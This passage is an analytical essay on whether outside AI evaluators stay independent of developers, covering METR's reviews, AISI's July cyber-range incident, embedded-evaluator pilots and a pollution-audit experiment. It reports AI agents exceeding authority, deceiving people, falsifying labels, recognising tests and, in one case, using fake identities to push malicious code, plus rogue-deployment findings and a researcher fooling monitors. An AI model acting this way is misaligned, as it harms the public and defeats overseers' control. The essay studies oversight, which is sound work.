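Continued access after the October review is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's staff were already working inside Anthropic when the review came out on 20 October, so Anthropic had granted that access before it saw the review. Anthropic could have retaliated immediately only by ending that access in the middle of a project. The better test will be whether METR gets comparable access in 2027.

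In November, METR reviewed the same risk report's section on automated research, with better terms and far more data than in October, when the reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. If the veto had made METR timid in October, one might expect the November review to be clearly harsher. The two are about equally critical, which is mildly reassuring, but they cover different subjects, so the comparison can't settle much.

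METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions deserves more suspicion than the tone of its reviews. In May, October and November, METR criticised the company's case or its account of a threshold, then agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. An honest reviewer would write this about a weak argument for a true conclusion, but so would a reviewer who wanted to look tough without doing the developer much damage.

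The May agreement rested partly on METR's own tests and on the public's experience with a model that anyone could use, so outsiders can check some of it. The October agreement is harder to check because the reviewers relied on a report that they themselves considered inadequate. I think the agreement was probably honest in each case, since METR's reasons fit what others have found about the models' limits. But METR has never told Anthropic in these reviews that its models were too dangerous to keep using, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if it did.

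### The Frontier Risk Report and the four developers

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, eleven days after the critical review of Anthropic's research-automation argument. In it, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

METR's finding was uncomfortable for all four companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

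METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could fail.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

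Two of the four companies clearly kept working with METR. Anthropic gave it Mythos 5 to test in June and let METR staff work inside the company from August. OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol in June, invited METR employees to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and named METR among its embedded assessors in November. The progress report, which covers March to June, lists further assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic but none at Google or Meta. That isn't evidence that either company excluded METR, because METR may not have asked them or may not have had the staff, and any later work may not be public.

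The report's design probably made retaliation less likely. METR stated its main conclusions about AI companies in general, so no single company bore all the embarrassment. In terms of the earlier illustration, a shared finding might raise the chance of losing access to 8% instead of 25%, and the evaluator would lose 1.5 units per developer. The disadvantage is that readers can't tell from a shared finding which company is the most dangerous, and a company with poor safeguards can escape notice.

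METR also has a financial interest in keeping developers willing to grant access, even though it refuses their money. It wrote the progress report for its supporters, and told them that "unprecedented access" had enabled it to produce the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. If developers withdrew access, METR would lose one of its best arguments for donations as well as its data.

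Developers could also retaliate without ending access. Companies had privately told METR about some of the incidents in the Frontier Risk Report. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. A company that regretted its candour could continue the arrangement next year but volunteer less, and METR might never know what it had missed.

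### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI's harshest finding about Anthropic came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

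| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 17 actions that make Anthropic's model look far worse than OpenAI's in the table arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Some later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the model's runs were not independent of one another. The difference between 21% and 3% therefore probably exaggerates how much more often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

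AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour, and published its account on 4 August. It named both developers and gave a count for each, so readers could compare them, which they can't do with METR's collective conclusions. It also said it had never before seen "risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting.

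Much of the report is about AISI's own mistakes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, which was normal for this kind of test. In several runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so that success appeared to the agent to require going beyond the intended limits. AISI admitted it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

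AISI may have emphasised its own errors to protect Anthropic, but a government institute doesn't usually volunteer that it let an AI agent reach members of the public. AISI also said its errors were only part of the explanation, because agents had behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Any bias could have gone either way, because the incident embarrassed AISI but also showed ministers why they were paying for such an institute.

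Anthropic's public response was polite. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely, and that it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more. OpenAI's comments in the same article were about a different case, in which the testing firm Irregular had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access and the models had broken into a real website. OpenAI kept working with Irregular, and the two were preparing a paper on how to contain models during tests.

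Anthropic followed up on 23 October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside a separate report by AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that both organisations considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed, it said, on whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because the models had become better at recognising a test.

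This disagreement is more informative than the polite statements. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since better training would be to its credit, while a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be as dangerous as its predecessor. AISI disagreed with Anthropic when it could have avoided the subject or let Anthropic's view stand.

AISI seems to have kept its access to both developers. In August it said it would continue to work closely with them on the investigation. In September it published its unflattering result on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it evidently worked with Anthropic up to the joint publication in October. A government institute may also have less to fear than METR, because a developer that shut out AISI would antagonize a state that could make testing compulsory.

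AISI announced that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, although the two were still discussing the scope. METR would know how to do this well, but AISI supports METR and Anthropic controls METR's access to Claude, so METR would be judging two organisations it depends on. A firm that investigates ordinary computer-security failures would have fewer ties to both.

### What a harsh report can prove

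All these reports contain findings that a developer would rather not see published. How much they should increase trust in the evaluator depends on how likely a captured evaluator would have been to publish the same findings. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an independent evaluator would publish a harsh finding 60% of the time and a captured one 20% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds that the evaluator is independent should move to 75% after one harsh report, because 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

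How confident a reader should be in the evaluator's independence after a harsh report also depends on how confident they were before it. A reader who thought there was only a 20% chance that the evaluator was independent would move to 43% after a single harsh report, and would be right to remain doubtful.

"Harsh" also covers reports that differ a good deal in how much they hurt the developer. The 60% and 20% can be split between reports that are harsh about the risk itself and reports that criticise the developer's evidence but agree that the risk is low. A captured evaluator would presumably find the latter much easier to write. The split below is invented too, but it keeps the same totals:

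| What the evaluator publishes | If independent | If captured | Chance of independence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| The evidence is poor, but the risk is low | 40% | 18% | 69% |
| No serious criticism | 40% | 80% | 33% |

METR's reviews of Anthropic in May and October belong in the middle row. They should raise a reader's trust in METR, but by less than their language suggests. The Frontier Risk Report comes closer to the top row because METR made a claim about danger inside the companies, though treating them together made the claim less damaging to each. AISI's account of its July tests is also closer to the top row because it reported what the models had done rather than how well a developer had argued.

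A second report criticizing Anthropic's evidence is weaker evidence of METR's independence than the first. If METR has learned from experience that Anthropic tolerates such criticism, even a timid METR would keep publishing it. A mild report doesn't always help readers distinguish an independent evaluator from a captured one, because both would write one if the model really were harmless.

The public record can be biased even if every evaluator is independent and every published report is trustworthy. If completely independent evaluators produced 60 harsh evaluations and 40 mild ones, and developers used their approval rights to block half of the harsh ones, the public would see 30 harsh reports and 40 mild ones. Readers would conclude that about 43% of evaluations find serious problems, when the true figure is 60%.

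Published reports also can't show which tests the evaluator never asked for. An evaluator that expects a refusal may not make the request, which leaves no document to leak. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power is public only because the two had already agreed on the check. Evaluators that no developer has ever invited, which may include the harshest, are also missing from the record.

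An evaluator can also expose something damaging without writing a harsh report. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, whose request for the files may have been its most useful contribution here. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

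One could look for softening more directly by comparing METR's reports on the downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models with its reports on models it tests with developers' help. But the two groups of models differ in ability, which might explain any difference in tone. Researchers studying other industries have avoided this problem by running experiments on auditors, but nobody seems to have run such experiments on AI evaluators.

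### Whether any developer has retaliated

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a leading AI developer excluding or punishing an outside evaluator because of a harsh finding. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were its own employees. Critics of the current arrangements mostly base their case on developers' power to retaliate. Gyges, for instance, contends that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". That fairly describes a voluntary arrangement, but it isn't an example of Anthropic revoking anything.

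The lack of a known case of retaliation is only some comfort. If evaluators were so afraid of losing access that they never published anything harsh, developers would have nothing to retaliate against. The harsh reports of 2026 matter because they show that evaluators did risk angering developers, at least moderately, and kept their access in the cases outsiders can check.

There have been too few such tests to say how safe it is to be harsh. Suppose evaluators have published four harsh reports and kept their access after all of them. If each report had carried a 25% chance of losing access, as in the first illustration, they would have kept it through all four about 32% of the time. At a 5% chance, they would have done so 81% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower figure by roughly 2.6 to 1. If the risk were 25% per report, the chance of keeping access every time would not fall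 below 5% until the eleventh harsh report.

Outsiders might also not hear about retaliation, since confidentiality terms can stop an evaluator from mentioning it. Even without such terms, an evaluator that a developer had quietly dropped might say nothing because it hopes to be invited back or doesn't want other developers to think of it as trouble.

Even the evaluator would struggle to recognise the mildest forms of retaliation. A developer can send the model three days later than last time, answer questions more slowly or assign a less helpful contact, and a rush to release the product could innocently explain each of these. METR's limited access to Mythos 5 in June, a month after its critical review, is consistent with either mild retaliation or an ordinary busy month at Anthropic. METR could help readers tell the two apart by publishing what it requested for every evaluation and when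 the developer provided it, so that they could compare the developer's treatment of METR before and after a harsh report.

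## Placing evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inan AI company's offices, with a login to its systems. Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for the company to send them information. They can look for records that nobody thought to offer, and they will notice sooner if people stop answering their questions. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and within two months both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some in, on rather different terms.

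### What embedding could fix

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise while a company is still using the model internally. For instance, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

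Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, they depend on whether monitors cover every place the model runs and on what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An outside evaluator can't learn either by prompting the model.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41 to 51% of samples. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

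Another week of the same tests would probably have left Apollo with the same doubt. Apollo would have benefited more from records of Astra's ordinary work inside OpenAI, where the model had less reason to suspect a test, and from records of what its training had rewarded. An outsider can get those records only from OpenAI.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator and had already taken steps towards becoming one. Still, part of its evidence is that people learned very little from its own test, and an evaluator doesn't gain much by admitting that.

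Developers also don't always volunteer bad news. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. An evaluator working inside the company might have heard about it much earlier, if the staff who knew had felt free to talk.

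### What working side by side could make worse

Anthropic has compared its own arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Nuclear regulators do something similar at power plants. The banking comparison also suggests a risk, because bank regulators are Kwak's main example of officials who came to see the world as the industry did. Sharing an office tends to make people feel they are on the same side.

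An embedded evaluator learns the company's vocabulary, has lunch with its safety staff and sees how hard they work, which can make it harder to report that their monitoring is poor. The developer can also recruit evaluators more easily because it can watch them work for weeks. METR's disclosure that Anthropic offered one of its evaluators a job came from this kind of close assessment.

Nobody seems to have measured whether placing evaluators inside AI companies makes them more lenient. It could also make them harsher, if they find worse problems than the company had told them about.

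One protection is for evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators working inside a company share only a high-level judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether they did a good job. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which of them are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR and co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face attack, accepts that outsiders will still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they should not also have to trust them on difficult questions of judgement.

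This is a good answer to the problem of closeness, but embedding makes it harder to carry out. The more deeply an evaluator is embedded, the more of its evidence the company wants to keep secret. For example, METR found some of Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. So embedding can bring evaluators closer to the people they judge and also make it harder for the public to check their findings.

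### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding evaluators.

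"Employee-level" access is a vague standard. A company's lawyers, salespeople and training engineers have access to different things, and a developer that fears theft will restrict even its researchers' access. A company could therefore meet this standard by giving evaluators the access of a fairly junior employee.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, was more specific. Its signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments inside the company. This would include systems, data and physical spaces, as well as candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees, but not customers' sensitive data.

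The letter also demands that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. If one team has grown too close to the company, another team's dissent may expose this. The letter further demands that evaluators be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board, so that a manager they criticise can't decide who hears the criticism.

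Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, run organisations that would embed evaluators in AI companies, so they were to some extent setting out the terms on which they hoped to work. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake in evaluation contracts. The signatories described embedding as a complement to public transparency rather than a replacement for it.

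Companies made a much looser commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic had signed by mid-October. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, a company could comply by commissioning a short outside test of the kind Apollo found uninformative. OpenAI later presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz noticed the omission and took it as a sign that the company was backing away from the stronger promise.

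### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. By 5 October, OpenAI had not named the outside organisation, and the three had not commented publicly.

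They later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. Korbak was in a good position to judge, having served as OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule and also been right about where OpenAI was heading. Details of a company's infrastructure could help an attacker, and a developer that can't control such details will be very reluctant to let evaluators in. But a company could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish people for helping outsiders find problems. Without knowing what the three researchers shared, one can't tell which happened here.

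Politicians and campaigners responded quickly to the dismissals. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) called the dismissals evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this conclusion is unsurprising, but it may be correct.

The law probably doesn't help the researchers much. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, as saying that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect those disclosures, but adds that this doesn't make the dismissals right.

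The open letter's fourth condition would protect embedded evaluators from retaliation, but none of the five conditions protects an employee who tells an evaluator something the company would rather keep quiet. Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from such employees. After the dismissals, anyone at OpenAI who wants to speak to an outsider has good reason to check first whether the conversation is allowed.

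### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. The other three will carry out assessments.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has divided this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

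- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control;
- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- if a model reasoned its way towards it, somebody could detect that reasoning.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and the behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers who can explain this material. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

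Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and judge how well the company's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

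METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR's staff can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have agreed only preliminarily to the second assessment, which would be another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

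These designs reflect a disagreement about what embedded evaluators are for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra doubts there is much to verify yet, arguing that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no company has made a public set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should behave more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them.

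Apollo's approach makes it hard for OpenAI to evade a refuted claim. Its weakness is that a developer can leave an awkward subject off the list of claims. METR's freedom to investigate anything that looks odd offers some protection against such omissions, but only within one training run.

### The rules inside the building

The pilots differ most obviously from ordinary working life in their restrictions on talking to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

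Apollo's evaluators also can't publish a claim solely on an approved researcher's word. If a researcher tells them that a past training run penalised models for suspicious-looking reasoning, for example, Apollo must either verify this independently, perhaps from the training records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, the company's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell its readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

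Attestation is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it turns out to be false. But the rule also shows OpenAI which remarks its employees made, or at least which subjects they discussed. When only a few people know about a training run, OpenAI could quickly work out who had mentioned it. A declined attestation will still be informative, provided Apollo describes the question clearly enough for readers to guess why OpenAI didn't want to answer.

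OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would do this before giving outsiders access to its most sensitive models, but if OpenAI interprets those grounds loosely, it could reject people it expects to be difficult. Readers could not know this unless Transluce told them.

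The team will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This is another normal security measure, but companies can usually monitor their own equipment, so OpenAI may be able to see which files interest the evaluators before they write anything.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models.

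This last rule goes against the main reason for embedding. Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise in models the public can't yet use. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, it can't say so in the public report.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee, or go directly to the committee. This is close to what the open letter's signatories wanted. If METR's agreement uses the same route, it would be complicated by the fact that Paul Christiano, a member of the committee, is married to one of the Hugging Face investigators.

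Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and temporary workspace. METR takes no fee either. OpenAI is providing the tools and computing for Apollo's tests.

OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for these placements. A cooling-off period could address the problem METR ran into at Anthropic if it bars the developer from recruiting an evaluator during the work and for some time afterwards. A rule that began only when the evaluator changed jobs would leave them free to negotiate a job with the developer while writing the report.

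The table sets the letter's five conditions beside what reports of Altman's pledge contained and what the pilots provide.

| Open letter, 18 September | Altman's pledge, 12 September | OpenAI's pilots, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts | Independent evaluators | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control; OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts and cooling-off |
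| Several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree | No detail reported | Four organisations, mostly working on separate questions |
| Open methods and terms, direct contact with the board, and narrow, time-limited redactions | No detail reported | Evaluators can explain their terms; Transluce has direct contact with a board committee; redactions can cover non-public information generally |
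| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | No detail reported | Transluce can take disputes to executives and the board committee |
| The access of senior staff who do comparable risk work | "Employee-like" access | Selected models, records and staff; no internal Slack |

Having four organisations satisfies the second condition less well than it seems to, because most of them are studying different things. OpenAI's critics will therefore rarely be able to compare two independent answers to the same question.

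### The argument over "employee-level" access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because "they help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

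Access to Slack would be valuable for much the same reason. Official documents record what a company decided, while messages show who objected, which problems people joked about and which warnings nobody answered. An evaluator who sees only the documents may get accurate information but underestimate how much staff disagreed or worried. Unrestricted access would raise privacy concerns because Slack also contains personal conversations and customers' problems, but OpenAI could have offered searches of relevant channels.

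Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak thinks embedded auditing works only if the auditors have the access of an employee and have not been hired by the company to do a specific job. This is the most important criticism, because it concerns what evaluators examine as well as how much access they have. When evaluators are hired for a specific job, the developer decides what they look at, whereas an employee who comes across something alarming in another team's work can usually follow it up.

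The critics are right about the wording. Transluce, which agreed to these terms and has reason to speak well of them, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners.

OpenAI has responded that this is a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The point about standards is a little weak, because the open letter had offered a draft two months earlier. The expectation of deeper relationships has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot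 with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access, though they haven't settled the details.

A better defence of the pilots is how much they improve on earlier evaluations. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and now it has six people for four months, or 24 person-months if all of them work full-time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over six person-months. The pilots probably give outside evaluators the deepest access OpenAI has ever allowed, including the checkpoints, training data and intervention records that earlier testers lacked.

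The right to describe the terms may prove even more valuable. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, even the terms were confidential. A year later, Transluce can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to let it see a set of transcripts, readers should find out, whereas under the old terms they might never have learned of the request.

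Apollo seems likely to use this right. It told readers not to be reassured by its low figures for GPT-6 Astra, and in February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator willing to publish "we could not tell" makes narrow access less dangerous, because the developer can't present a partial check as a full one. But the access is still narrow, and a report that admits many gaps could still leave the main question open.

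Apollo Research had warned in September that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. The pilots provide fairly good resources but less adequate access. Under the published terms, it is unclear how much the findings will influence OpenAI's decisions, since a critical report doesn't oblige the company to delay a release or change a training run.

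### Progress at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic has come closer to fulfilling its pledge. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This level of access nearly meets the open letter's standard. By contrast, an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive talk with Apollo until OpenAI has been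 told.

Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, which was a concession because it still held a veto over the critical review METR published that same month. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

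Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's report of 5 November don't fit this description very well. The work began two months before the October announcement, so an older agreement may have governed it. METR's next report should show whether the narrower categories are being applied. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, its terms will differ less from OpenAI's in practice than they do on paper.

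Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help meet the letter's second condition. Accenture needs closer scrutiny under the first condition, because a large consultancy may have other business with an AI company, and readers should know how much. Evaluators with full access will still learn little if they don't know which logs to open, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, rightly noted that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

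There is much less evidence of embedding at Google DeepMind. In October, a month after Hassabis's post, Apollo reported on its tests of the company's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. In one case it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This was a conventional outside test, and it had the usual weakness that embedding is supposed to address.

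Google had also taken part in a different kind of experiment before the pledges. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Both sides first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model then went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that kept each side's material hidden from the other. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

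This method avoids almost all the closeness of embedding, since evaluators don't have to work in Google's offices. Google also can't train its model on questions it has never seen. But the method works only for questions that an evaluator can write beforehand, so it couldn't reveal that a company's monitors had a blind spot or that staff had ignored an alarm. The two approaches would complement each other well, because embedded evaluators could find out what to ask and blind tests could check some of the answers.

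For xAI and Microsoft, there is little public evidence beyond Musk's and Nadella's posts. Both companies have testing agreements with CAISI, but those predate the pledges and don't place a private evaluator inside either company.

By early December, METR's November report was the main published result of deep access at any developer since the pledges. OpenAI's pilots had barely started. Apollo's list of publications on 3 December contained no report from its pilot, and Transluce's six-week pilot was just due to begin, so it should end around mid-January 2027.

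## Choosing rules that make an evaluator harder to capture

OpenAI picked the four organisations now assessing it, and Anthropic picked METR. Most industries with outside auditors work the same way, except that the company usually pays the auditor too. The best evidence on what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

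### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

On paper, this system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

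The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Pay: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Re-measurement: engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
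- Bonus: in the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was really there in both groups.

Under the old rules, many of the auditors' reports were false. For particles in chimney gas, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a made-up number looks plausible and attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

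Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, so a few extremely dirty plants account for part of the difference. They think those extreme readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in emissions, which seems more precise than the evidence allows.

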